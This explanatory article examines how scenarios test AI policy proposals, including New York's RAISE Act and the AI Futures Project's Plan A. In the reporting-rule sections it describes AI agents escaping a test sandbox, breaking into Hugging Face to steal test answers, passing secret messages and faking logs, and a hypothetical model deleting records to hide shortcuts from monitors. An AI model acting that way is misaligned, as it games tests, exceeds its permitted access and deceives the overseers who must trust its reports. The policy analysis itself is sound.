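# Testing AI policy proposals with scenarios, and how the public can evaluate them

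## What does it mean to test an AI policy proposal in a scenario?

A scenario is a step-by-step account of one way the future could go, specific enough that a reader can check it for gaps. Military planners, oil companies and governments have written scenarios since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly to prepare for events they could not predict. Some AI policy researchers now use them more narrowly, to test a proposed law, treaty or programme. They suppose someone adopts it and work out what everyone involved would do next. This can show that a proposal that sounds reasonable in summary depends on somebody acting against their own interest, or on a technology nobody has built.

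### What a proposal contains

A fully stated policy proposal has four parts: an actor, an action, a mechanism and an expected effect. In a retraining programme for people who lose their jobs to AI, for example, a government (the actor) pays for courses (the action), workers use their new skills to move into other jobs (the mechanism), and employment recovers (the effect). The mechanism is usually the weakest part. Workers moved into new kinds of jobs after earlier waves of automation, but the AI Futures Project, in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, asks what happens if AI can do all office work and then solves robotics, so that it also takes the jobs that retrained workers were supposed to move into. The retraining proposal assumes this won't happen. That is a load-bearing assumption, which means the whole proposal fails if the assumption is false.

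The AI Futures Project is a small American nonprofit, and it worries about larger things than retraining. So do most of the people who write scenarios about AI, and they share a few terms:

- *Compute* is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. It interests policymakers because chips are physical goods, which a government can count or stop at a border.
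- *Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task.
- An *intelligence explosion* is rapid, self-reinforcing progress once AI systems do AI research themselves, with each improved system speeding up work on the next.
- *Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, sets the bar at a method that still works when humans can no longer give the system accurate feedback.
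- *Verification* covers the technical and legal means by which parties to an agreement check that the others comply, such as inspections of data centres.

A city can try a road toll for six months and drop it if traffic gets worse. Proposals about superintelligence can rarely be tested this way, partly because they concern events without precedent. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) compared predicting the arrival of superhuman AI to predicting the course of World War 3, and thought the AI case was an even greater departure from past cases. In *AI Scenarios 2030*, the British Government Office for Science (2026) calls this deep uncertainty, meaning that nobody knows even the range of possible outcomes and that collecting more data does not resolve the uncertainty.

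The other obstacle is that a policy's effects depend on how other people respond. If one country limits how much compute its companies may use for training, whether that makes anyone safer depends on whether companies elsewhere slow down too or take the chance to catch up. A small pilot would not show which would happen, because a limit on one minor laboratory gives a rival government no reason to react. And if the worst fears about superintelligence are right, people might not be able to recover from a failed trial and try again.

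### Forecasts, explorations and recommendations

People use the word "scenario" for documents that serve different purposes, so a serious objection to one kind may not apply to another. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide for people who commission or use studies of the future, sorts scenarios by the question the user wants answered: what will happen, what can happen, or how someone can reach a given target.

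A forecast answers the first question by stating what the author expects, ideally with a probability attached. *AI 2027* is a forecast in the form of a story, which follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from the unreliable AI agents of mid-2025 towards superhuman AI. It has two endings, says it recommends neither, and gives its goal as "predictive accuracy". Readers could still mistake what it was predicting. The year in the title was the authors' most likely date for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area. Their median dates, by which they thought its arrival as likely as not, were somewhat later. Seven months after publication, they added a note explaining this. A story has to give each event a date, and it has no natural place to show how unsure the author is of that date.

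An exploratory scenario describes what could happen, and is normally one of a set. The Government Office for Science, for example, published five scenarios for 2030. In the mildest, "Slow Burn", progress slows and AI outperforms humans at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In the most extreme, "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them, while developers racing each other neglect safety. The office did not estimate how likely each scenario is, and expects the real future to mix elements of several. It would therefore be fair to criticize the set for leaving out a future that matters or including one that makes no sense, but not because "Slow Burn" never happened.

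A prescriptive scenario shows what the author thinks should happen and what would follow. The main example in this field is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, which lays out "Plan A", a US-China agreement that delays superintelligence to 2040. *AI 2040* is described by its authors as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". They do not expect governments to adopt the plan, but they do predict what would happen if governments did. The objection that Washington and Beijing will never sign such a deal therefore doesn't contradict the forecast, though it may matter a great deal for other reasons. An argument that the deal would collapse within a year does contradict it directly.

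People use the word "scenario" in different ways. *Scenario types and techniques* counts forecasts as a type of scenario because many practitioners do, though it acknowledges that the people who developed the scenario method would have refused to.

### Where the methods came from

The oldest ancestor of this method is the war game. Schuurman (2019), in *A Game of Contexts*, describes the one that Georg Leopold von Reiswitz designed and the King of Prussia sponsored for his army in 1812. Two teams of officers sat in separate rooms and handed written orders to an umpire, who could forbid unrealistic moves. Afterwards they discussed the decisions each side had made. In 1824 Reiswitz's son added maps, dice and tables that converted each throw into combat results. Prussian officers used such games for training and, increasingly, to test specific military plans. By the 1870s some of them were frustrated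 with the tables. The rules gave attackers who had lost a third of their men crossing open ground a good chance of winning on numbers, though in a real battle their morale would have collapsed long before. In 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois removed the dice and tables and let the umpire decide the results, provided he explained his reasons afterwards. The same basic arrangement survives in the tabletop exercise, a role-playing game in which people take the parts of governments or companies and respond to unfolding events. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 of these for *AI 2027*.

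Written scenarios came out of nuclear strategy. In the 1950s Herman Kahn worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces the method to a distinction he and his colleague Irwin Mann drew there between statistical uncertainty, which concerns random fluctuations and can be handled mathematically, and "real" uncertainty, which comes from people's differing assumptions and objectives and which calculation can't remove. Kahn's scenarios addressed the second kind by asking how a situation might come about step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. The name came from Hollywood, where a scenario was the outline of a proposed film; according to *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (Mechanical Dolphin, 2024), the screenwriter Leo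 Rosten brought it to RAND. *The Use of Scenarios* (Kahn, 1967) recommended scenarios as artificial "case histories" for subjects with too few real ones, which is close to the reason AI researchers give today. Kahn also valued them for revealing "branching points dependent upon critical choices". In current usage, a branch is a point where an actor could choose differently, followed through to its consequences. Kahn denied that scenarios were predictions, and he warned against sticking to the most probable course of events, because real history often looks implausible in advance.

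*Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) is a first-hand account of how the oil company Shell brought the method into business. Since 1965 Shell had used a planning system that looked six years ahead and was based on the assumption that existing trends would continue. In 1971 the company began experimenting with scenarios. The planners first produced four internally consistent futures, with different assumptions about growth, taxes and rival fuels, but top management could not use them. The planners then studied the main actors one at a time, asking what each stood to gain. They calculated that Iran's reserves would start to fall within several years, so Iran would want to stop expanding production and raise prices instead. The Arab oil embargo and a steep rise in prices came in late 1973, and Shell's scenarios became famous for having prepared its managers for a crisis, though not for when it would happen.

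Historians have been more skeptical about this. Fosbrook doubts that anyone can link the scenarios directly to better strategy or higher profits at Shell, and credits much of their reputation to business publishing. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), which draws on the scenario archives, argues that Shell also used the scenarios to promote a future favourable to oil companies, at a time when producing countries and environmentalists were both talking about limits. AI scenarios can also be advocacy that looks like analysis.

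### Many futures or one plan

By the 1970s, scenario planning had several national styles. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, report in their history *Living in the Futures* that the American school came to assign probabilities, the French school concentrated on what should happen, and Shell avoided both and asked only that a story be plausible. These three approaches correspond fairly well to forecasts, prescriptive scenarios and exploratory scenarios.

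Governments mostly built institutions for studying several possible futures. Sweden set up a Secretariat for Futures Studies in the early 1970s, at first inside the Prime Minister's Office. Haikola (2023) notes in *Framtidens fragmentering* that the secretariat's founders wanted it to stimulate public debate as well as inform policy. Finland's parliament created a temporary Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2001, according to the School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021). Canada turned an existing government policy think tank into a foresight centre in 2010.

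These bodies usually use scenarios for scenario planning, which means building several contrasting futures in order to prepare for all of them. Planners look for robust policies, which perform acceptably across many futures rather than best in one. The Government Office for Science left all British policy out of its five AI futures so that officials from any department could test their own policies against the same backgrounds.

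Scenario scrutiny instead begins with one proposal and puts it inside a story. The author tries to write a scenario in which governments or companies adopt the proposal and it makes the world better, and sees whether the story can stay plausible. The AI Futures Project compares this to war planning. Other generals can't usefully criticise a plan as vague as "land everyone and drive for the capital". They need details such as which beach an army will land on, which city it will take and by what date, and where it will dig in against a counterattack.

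Passing is only a minimum requirement. The group compares it to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which a client should insist on seeing but should not treat as a reason to award the contract. A scenario also follows only one path, and an author who has spent months on the details may start to think that path is likelier than it is. The group therefore recommends writing several scenarios with different starting conditions, which makes scrutiny more like planning. The easiest way to tell the two methods apart is that planning keeps the set of futures fixed, while scrutiny keeps the proposal fixed.

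### What a test can examine

A scenario can test whether a proposal is coherent, whether it still works if key actors behave differently, and whether anyone can carry it out.

Coherence means that the parts fit together and happen in a possible order. In an early version of the AI Futures Project's own plan, the United States and China agreed to pause development before AI systems became superhuman programmers. While writing it, the group noticed that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop the technology, and changed its view of what governments should be doing now. The group could not have found this problem from the phrase "a verified pause" alone, because the phrase contains no dates.

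Key actors are the governments, companies and other bodies whose choices can make a proposal succeed or fail. Scenario writers tend to portray them as cooperative. A country that was racing to build advanced AI before it signed an agreement probably still has reasons to race afterwards, and may look for a way out. The AI Futures Project suggests asking at each point whether every actor is doing what best serves its interests, and then varying the assumptions, such as by supposing that a chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator or that China has time to build up its own chip industry. In a comment on the group's essay, one reader objected that self-interest is a poor guide to governments whose leaders act on ego or whim, citing recent American tariffs. The objection seems right, though the group does allow for actors who are ignorant or fail to coordinate, as long as the scenario's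 author states the reason. Kahn went a little further in 1967, advising scenario writers to allow for a realistic amount of paranoia in decision-makers. A test that varies only the actors' incentives, and not their temperament or competence, will make the proposal look more likely to succeed than it is.

The last thing to test is whether anyone can carry the proposal out. Somebody must have the legal authority, votes, staff and equipment, and must also want to use them. Even if a treaty is coherent and would be stable once in force, there might be no government willing to sign it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo and his five co-authors published Plan A knowing that Congress was gridlocked and relations with China were tense. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was "still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably would not listen.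 That is a fair defence of giving the advice, since what governments are willing to do can change quickly after a shock, but it does not identify who would have to act or what would persuade them. To test that part of a proposal, the scenario has to start before adoption and show which officials make the decision, what powers they use, and why they agree to something they had previously refused.

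## How does writing out a scenario expose a weak proposal?

Scenario scrutiny, as the AI Futures Project described it in October 2025, relies on the author repeatedly asking two questions. The first is "what happens next?" The second is whether the world is in what economists call a Nash equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing and the limits it faces. If an actor could do better by acting differently, the author has to let it do so or explain why it doesn't.

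### The weaknesses it brings out

Writing out a scenario can show that some proposals contain few specifics. The AI Futures Project gives the example of calling for the democratic, multinational development of artificial general intelligence. Hardly anyone would object to that, but a scenario writer soon has to decide which countries join, where the chips are, and what happens when the members disagree about releasing a model. The group calls such phrases "applause lights", though it acknowledges that some people who call for multinational development do have a plan.

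Other proposals stop too early. Many American strategies aim to beat China to artificial general intelligence, but the group quotes a scenario from the essayist Gwern about what happens next. The United States wins and shows off its system, and China declares a national emergency and starts a programme that will catch up in a year. The American government could spend that year hacking Chinese laboratories, asking the United Nations to approve air strikes, selling China a licence, or just enjoying the economic growth. These options need very different preparations, and some could start a war. Gwern argues that someone who can't choose among them doesn't know what they want to achieve by winning.

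The retraining programme relies on a bad analogy with earlier machines. Displaced workers might still find jobs where customers want a human, but a scenario writer has to ask how many such jobs there are and what outcome the companies renting out AI labour would want.

Liability law misses the main problem, at least in the scenario the group has in mind. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain uses a system called Agent-4 to speed up its research fiftyfold, without knowing whether Agent-4 is aligned. A Chinese competitor is two months behind, so OpenBrain would lose its lead by shutting Agent-4 down, but it may lose control of the system if it keeps going. A law making developers pay for the harm they cause might have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it would do little to change this decision. The people making it fear losing the race more than a lawsuit, and a catastrophe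 may leave no courts to enforce the law.

The equilibrium question matters most for treaties, whose signatories may still want to race. Treaty plans can also contain inconsistencies, which are harder to see from a summary because they often concern the order of events. One such inconsistency was the missing verification technology in the group's own plan. In response, the group added a programme called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", after the American crash programme for Covid vaccines. This change is the best evidence in the post that the method works, because the group believed in the plan. The other proposals were short versions that the group wrote to knock down, and it admits that they are oversimplified.

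### A 72-hour reporting rule, followed through

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the developer of a frontier model (a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) must report any "critical safety incident" to a new state office within 72 hours. That period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Legislators wrote that prompt reports would let public authorities keep track of emerging risks.

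Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. The Act defines catastrophic risk by the possibility of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
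- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Suppose in March 2027 a large developer finds that a model it uses internally has been deleting records of its work to hide its shortcuts from the monitoring team. The company decides this meets the last definition and reports it two days later.

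Not much has to happen next. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Officials have to review it, but they have no deadline, and the reporting section gives them no power to make the company stop using the model. They may pass the report to other government bodies, but a competitor whose model behaves the same way may never learn of the incident. The public can't request the report, and will see only anonymized, aggregated information in annual reports that begin in 2028. If the company discovers ten days later that the model did the same thing on forty other projects, it may amend its report but doesn't have to.

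So even if the company is honest, the wording doesn't require it to update the report and provides no way to warn others. The office could fix some of this itself, since the Act allows it to consider rules requiring more information after an incident.

**The company calls it minor.** Now suppose the company's lawyers decide that the same records were deleted by a software bug. The Act blocks the most obvious evasion, because a reasonable belief that something happened starts the clock even if the company never formally determines that it did. But most of the definitions require somebody to have been hurt already, and the one that doesn't has several conditions that must all be met. Deleting records looks deceptive, yet lawyers could argue for months about whether it shows a materially increased risk of fifty deaths, and only the company has the evidence.

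A similar incident happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated computing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to steal the answers to their test. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the breach with the definition of a critical safety incident, which is identical in the laws of New York, California and Illinois, and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. The last condition in the definition was the hardest to meet, because a theft of test answers that injured nobody is far less serious than mass death.

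California's law, SB 53, was already in force. In August, a deputy director in the state's emergency services office told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That finding makes the deception condition look easier to meet than it did in July, but it leaves open whether the hack met the catastrophic risk condition.

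A reporting law is most useful if it catches early warning signs that look minor when they happen. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several such signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But under New York's wording, a company that investigates less learns fewer of the facts that would trigger its reporting deadline.

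The penalties do little to change this. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A "large" developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum first fine is less than 0.2 percent of its revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the attorney general can seek these penalties only from large ones, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) explains.

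An earlier version of the bill would have done better in this branch. According to Best Law Firms, it also covered events that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* lists the earlier version's maximum fines as $10 million and $30 million. The final version moved key definitions closer to California's but kept the stricter deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

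After the breach, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the proposed wording, which would cover conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover another breach like the one at Hugging Face, but not the model that deletes its own records, because no third party is involved.

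The company might file an honest report that nobody reads because the office has no staff. New York's governor announced the office's first full-time hire, a deputy director, on September 21, 2026, a little over three months before enforcement begins (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the attorney general set up a separate enforcement unit and was still hiring for it.

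If the company files its report on the deleted records on time and nobody at the office opens it until the summer, the office hasn't missed a deadline, because it has none for reviewing reports. The office may have enough money, since large developers must pay its running costs, but it also needs people who can tell a dangerous incident from a harmless one, and the developers want to hire those people too. Legislators could add a deadline for the review, but without those people the office would mostly sign off on reports without properly assessing them.

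Understaffing also makes the definition harder to fix, because widening it to include near misses would send many more reports to the same few people. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking companies for a simple notice at first when a full report would interfere with handling the incident, and giving them longer to report most other events. That seems better than one deadline for everything. Changing the 72-hour deadline to 24 hours or a week would fix none of these failures.

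### Critics and supporters of regulation both use it

The AI Futures Project credits Neil Chilson with using scenarios against AI legislation before it did. Chilson is a lawyer and computer scientist who held a senior job at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. His 2024 essay *Red Teaming AI Legislation*, in Out of Control, concerns SB 1047, a California bill on the dangers of large AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws. Chilson thought that people who red team AI models should also red team their bills, by assuming that officials would act on their own career interests and beliefs.

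In one of his scenarios, set in 2030, a faulty software update stops millions of computers from starting. It causes $400 million of damage, and a woman suffers severe kidney damage when her home dialysis machine fails. A small firm's tool had checked the update using a well-known developer's model. The prosecutor wants a famous defendant with money, so he goes after the developer. The bill set a threshold of $500 million, but it also covered other grave harms "of comparable severity", and $400 million is arguably comparable. The developer had to take "reasonable care", and the accident becomes the main evidence that it didn't. A judge might never decide whether this reading is right, because companies often settle cases they expect to win.

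In the other scenario, an official wants to stop all AI development. An earlier draft required developers to certify a model's safety to a state agency before training it, and the official could have claimed that training had to wait until the agency accepted the certificate. The later draft only required developers to "transmit" their safety plans. Chilson thought this made that claim harder to make, though the official could still open an investigation the same day and perhaps ask a court to halt the work.

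Chilson's scenarios are useful because each abuse they describe depends on particular words that a legislator can change. But he tests only for too much enforcement. He writes no scenario in which the bill does not become law and something goes wrong that it would have prevented, and he calls the threat "deeply hypothetical". Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local after the Hugging Face breach that he believed SB 1047 would have covered it. Testing for only one kind of failure also hides a trade-off. A phrase like "comparable severity" lets a sensible prosecutor deal with an incident nobody foresaw, but it also lets an ambitious one stretch the law. New York's narrower list leaves less room for either.

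In his satire *Brussels 2031*, Tim Hwang imagines European procedure carrying on as usual, with "no crisis, no villain, and no malice". He keeps count of the European Union's documents about AI and the data centres it switches on, and ends with seven hundred strategy documents and eleven data centres. Many of the jokes show how a rule or procedure could produce a bad result. When the Commission consults the public about its consultations, only the trade associations of the companies it wants to restrain have enough staff to answer all 47 questions. Later, AI companies respond to the rules by selling Europeans a worse version of their models, and the Commission reprimands them under those same rules.

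Hwang tests whether rules that are each reasonable can together defeat their purpose, which is easy to miss when reading them one at a time. He is much better at describing the immediate effects than at working out how people would eventually adjust to them. Over several years of decline, no government breaks with the others and no voters punish anyone, and he gives no serious reason for this. He also treats the harms that Europe avoids as a joke, though a fair test would have to count them.

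Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants federal regulation, supports its own proposal with a story, Morgan Plummer's *The Frontier Scenario*. In it, a fictional company called Unicorn AI crosses a spending and computing threshold and has to file a safety plan. Ten to twelve federal examiners move in permanently, as they do at the largest American banks. Unicorn notifies the government 45 days before it starts using a new model internally, and a separate team gets 30 days to test the model. The testers find that it is better at hacking than Unicorn's own tests had shown. Unicorn has seven days to respond, and its safety plan requires it to stop internal deployment while it fixes the problem. The regulator later makes the improved test a minimum standard for everyone.

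Plummer presents the scenario as an illustration, not a prediction, and it does show that the pieces fit together in a workable order. It also deals properly with one incentive, which is Unicorn's reason to lie about how much of its research is done by AI systems. Unicorn must report that share every quarter, and lying is risky because the examiners make their own estimate.

Otherwise the company behaves very well. Its own plan sets the limits at which it must stop, so it has a reason to set them as high as the regulator will accept, but it never tries to. It also doesn't seem to mind the delay. If the testers start at once and report on their last day, 37 of the 45 days have passed by the time Unicorn's response is due, and the repairs have hardly begun. A company with a rival two months behind would then have a strong reason to fight the finding or hide the model's abilities from the testers.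 Chilson gives the bad motives to officials, while nobody in Plummer's story has them, so readers can test either story by giving those motives to someone else.

### How much a pass or a failure proves

If a policy would help, there should be at least one plausible story in which it does. The AI Futures Project calls failure to write that story "a big red flag", which seems about right, though it isn't quite conclusive because the author may lack imagination or know too little about how governments work. Writing the story shows only that success is possible, and with enough convenient events almost any proposal succeeds in some story. The group's comparison with a builder's blueprint also suggests that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient.

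A harder objection concerns marginal policies, which aim to improve matters slightly. Ten modest measures might each leave a scenario's outcome unchanged but together prevent a disaster, so anyone who tested them separately would reject all ten. The group concedes that the method works best for "grand plan" proposals. For marginal policies, it suggests looking for a scenario in which the measure does matter, then asking how likely that scenario is and how far the author had to "contort the mainline scenario into a pretzel" to get there.

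For the reporting rule, such a scenario is easy to find. OpenAI had detected irregular activity by May 2026. If it had reported this, and an official had understood the report and made the company tighten its tests, the July breach might not have happened. This would have required a wider definition, a candid company and a competent official with some authority, but none of these is far-fetched. The rule would deserve support as part of a larger programme, even though it would help little in OpenBrain's race.

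Whether a proposal appears to work also depends on the background story. Liability fails in *AI 2027* because the danger is a misaligned system in the middle of a race. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI would expect courts to survive the disaster and developers to have reason to fear them, so liability might work well in that person's scenario. The group accepts this, and says that the two sides would then at least be arguing about which future is more plausible. That is an improvement, but whoever writes the background can still make a rival's proposal look foolish without examining it closely.

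Leaders also don't always follow their incentives. The reader who raised this about American tariffs gave a second example, in which Xi Jinping insults Donald Trump on television over AI development. The two countries' incentives would barely change, but the reader was certain that American policy would shift anyway. The group could add wounded pride to ignorance and failed coordination as accepted reasons for such behaviour. But an author who can use wounded pride freely can justify any plot, so it's safer to use it against a proposal than in its favour. Even if leaders were perfectly rational, a situation could have more than one equilibrium. It might be stable for two countries to race or for both to hold back under inspection, and asking whether the world is in equilibrium doesn't tell the author how to get from one to the other.

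The group concedes that scenarios have drawbacks besides the danger of becoming attached to one story. A scenario doesn't show how sure its author is of each part or which details are important, so critics may spend their time on ones that don't matter. Footnotes and supplements help make both clear. Scenarios are also long, so a busy official needs a list of the main ideas to go with them, although the group thinks even a one-page scenario is better than none.

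The most troubling drawback is that an author can grow more confident by writing a detailed story while remaining confused about the parts it skips. The group answers that outside reviewers can point out the skipped parts, and that authors are still less confused after writing a scenario than after writing an abstract argument. The only evidence it offers for that comparison is its own experience.

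## How did one group test a plan for delaying superintelligence?

The AI Futures Project has applied scenario scrutiny most thoroughly to its own proposal, Plan A. Its team spent most of a year on *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026, which follows the plan year by year until 2040. More than a dozen supplements cover subjects such as verification, economics and secret AI projects. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal. The United States and China would jointly regulate the most advanced AI, so that neither has to cut corners on safety for fear that the other will race ahead.

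The AI Futures Project thinks companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years. It expects a race to end badly even if the winner's systems do what they are told, because a few people would control the world's only superintelligent systems for some months and could use them to take over. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted, and Plan A delays it by ten years.

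### What the two governments agree to

Scott Alexander's essay *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) is the fullest short account of the agreement. Alexander wrote small parts of the scenario but speaks only for himself in the essay.

The agreement starts with new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. The two governments order all these firms to supply only licensed customers, and both send inspectors to check.

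Next, the two countries have to find the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres that are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power station produces. The countries can trace many of the others through sales records. The group estimates that the two countries could locate about 98.5 percent of existing chips this way.

The chips then go to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each country's auditors can inspect what the other is doing. This requires monitoring equipment that Alexander expects will take one to two years to develop. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the cost would be modest: less than $10 billion for the first equipment, and perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent added to the price of each new data centre for monitoring.

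AI companies also have to publish how they train their models and what their research computers are doing, though they can keep their customers' conversations and the models' weights private. Outsiders can then check for unsafe practices and see what values a company is building into its systems. Dozens of other companies can catch up, which makes it harder for any one company to dominate. Publication should also discourage companies from looking for better algorithms, since competitors would get the results too. The group wants progress to come mostly from adding chips, because inspectors can count chips. According to a podcast host who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement, co-author Romeo Dean has since accepted that regulators would be mostly responsible for slowing algorithmic progress.

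Both countries then limit how capable AI may become, and they raise this ceiling together. Existing companies keep training and selling models below it. In the mid-2030s, the countries stop raising the ceiling at roughly the level of the best human experts, and millions or even billions of copies of AI systems at that level work on alignment. Nobody has to trust these systems completely yet, because they run in data centres they can't easily escape from and AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them. If alignment is still unsolved after several years, the pause can continue indefinitely.

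The last part of the agreement is a threat called "mutually assured compute destruction". By the mid-2030s the world would have far more chips than when the deal began. If the deal then collapsed, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox, the race would restart with ten or even a hundred times as much compute and go much faster than before. So each side must be able to destroy the data centres the other has built since signing. This threat should deter cheating, and if it doesn't, destroying the data centres should return both countries to roughly where they started.

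People would still see rapid change during this slowdown. In the scenario, the American economy grows by about 85 percent a year in 2032 and 2033, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. A "citizen's dividend" paid out of the new wealth supports everyone else. The plan is therefore far from a ban on AI, though opponents often treat it as one.

### A wise America and a self-interested China

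The scenario assumes that the United States makes good choices, while every other country acts in its own interests, including by trying to thwart the United States. Astral Codex Ten describes this as making America wise by "narrative fiat".

This rule makes sense in a recommendation addressed to Washington. A chess coach who suggests a move assumes the player will make it, then looks for the opponent's best reply. Similarly, the rule lets the authors ask whether an excellent American policy would still fail because of China's actions.

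First, China could refuse to sign. The authors argue that its leaders have two reasons to accept: they share many of the Americans' worries about rapid change and losing control of AI, and they are behind, so a tie that both sides can enforce is better than the result they are heading for. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a defender of the plan added that Chinese leaders who lost the race might lose power or even be killed. But the commenter acknowledged that these leaders do not seem to see AI this way yet, and treat it as an important economic and military technology, much as the American government does. If the commenter is right, the plan also needs Chinese leaders to change their minds about AI by 2029, because governments act on their interests as they understand them. The authors can't stipulate that change without breaking their own rule.

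The rule leaves American behaviour untested. The story depends on the United States keeping to the plan for more than a decade, through the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, either of which could produce a president who wants to leave the agreement. It doesn't depend on the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it, which the authors put at only 5 to 20 percent. The scenario explains America's continued compliance by supposing that AI forecasting systems become so trustworthy that voters and politicians follow their advice. Alexander calls this the authors' "excuse". It is also partly circular, because the agreement has to survive long enough for people to build and learn to trust the advisers that are supposed to preserve it.

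An American government that always chooses well presumably doesn't cheat, though Chinese leaders would have to plan for the possibility that it will. The plan offers China some protection because its inspections apply to both countries. But a Chinese official testing it would want to reverse the rule, so that China always chooses well and America takes every advantage it can get. Publishing that version would be a good test of whether the agreement is as even-handed as its authors think.

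When readers had trouble telling which parts of the story were aspirations and which were meant to be realistic, Thomas Larsen, another of the authors, pointed to the group's supplement on the plan's assumptions, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*. Readers need that distinction because the story alone makes Plan A look safer than the authors believe it is. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopt the plan, and calls this "playing Russian roulette with everyone", though he thinks every alternative is worse. In a comment on Mowshowitz's post, the team also gave a chance of about 50 percent that the deal would dissolve or become significantly degraded before 2040, so the story, in which it holds for the whole period, shows one of the better outcomes.

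### The four plans it rejected

The group wrote shorter scenarios for four other plans, which it regards as the main ways the United States could respond. In the scenarios, the 2028 presidential election is largely about AI, and in 2029 the country commits to one of the plans.

In Plan B, the American government sabotages rival AI projects instead of negotiating. If the sabotage works, American developers have more time to make their systems safe. But China gets nothing in return for falling further behind, so it has strong reasons to retaliate and to protect its projects better. The scenario ends ambiguously.

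Plan C relies on the leading American company to slow down and use its lead to work on safety. The outcome depends mostly on how long the lead is. The AI Futures Project expects it to be short and doubts that the leading company would give it up voluntarily. Kokotajlo also thinks that solving alignment will probably take more than a few months. If he is right, a company three months ahead would use up its lead before solving the problem, and would have to either let a competitor pass it or continue anyway.

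Plan D is the race, in which neither the companies nor the government holds back. The authors expect people to lose control of their AI systems as the systems become superintelligent. If the companies somehow succeed at alignment, whoever controls the winning systems gains the power to rule everyone else.

Plan S is a shutdown in which governments halt the development of more advanced AI, perhaps for decades. The authors take it more seriously than any other alternative to Plan A, and one of them told a reader that it "might even be better than Plan A". They chose Plan A mainly because they don't expect any agreement to last for decades. Alexander points to the New START treaty on nuclear weapons, which Russia and the United States stopped observing in full in 2023 and which expired in 2026, and to the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. If a shutdown collapsed after twenty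 years, the race would resume, and nobody would have had expert-level AI to help solve alignment. Under Plan A, at least some of that work would be done.

One reader of the announcement answered that governments could destroy the factories that make advanced chips, along with the machines those factories depend on. If the agreement then collapsed, rebuilding the industry might take ten to twenty years, leaving time to negotiate another agreement. One author thought this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried about hidden chips. A secret project with 100,000 of them might give a country a significant advantage if the world had given up advanced AI, but wouldn't give it much of one if legal, expert-level AI were widespread.

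The choice between Plan A and Plan S depends on how long an agreement would last and how dangerous a secret project would be. The authors estimated both, but they didn't write out Plan S in enough detail to test those estimates properly. The author who worked on the short scenarios said that they were less detailed than the main one, and that both B and S ended without a definite outcome. The authors spent a year on Plan A, which exposed it to more criticism than the alternatives but also gave them many more chances to repair it. Because the four alternatives were only sketched, comparing them with the repaired Plan A can't show that Plan A is best.

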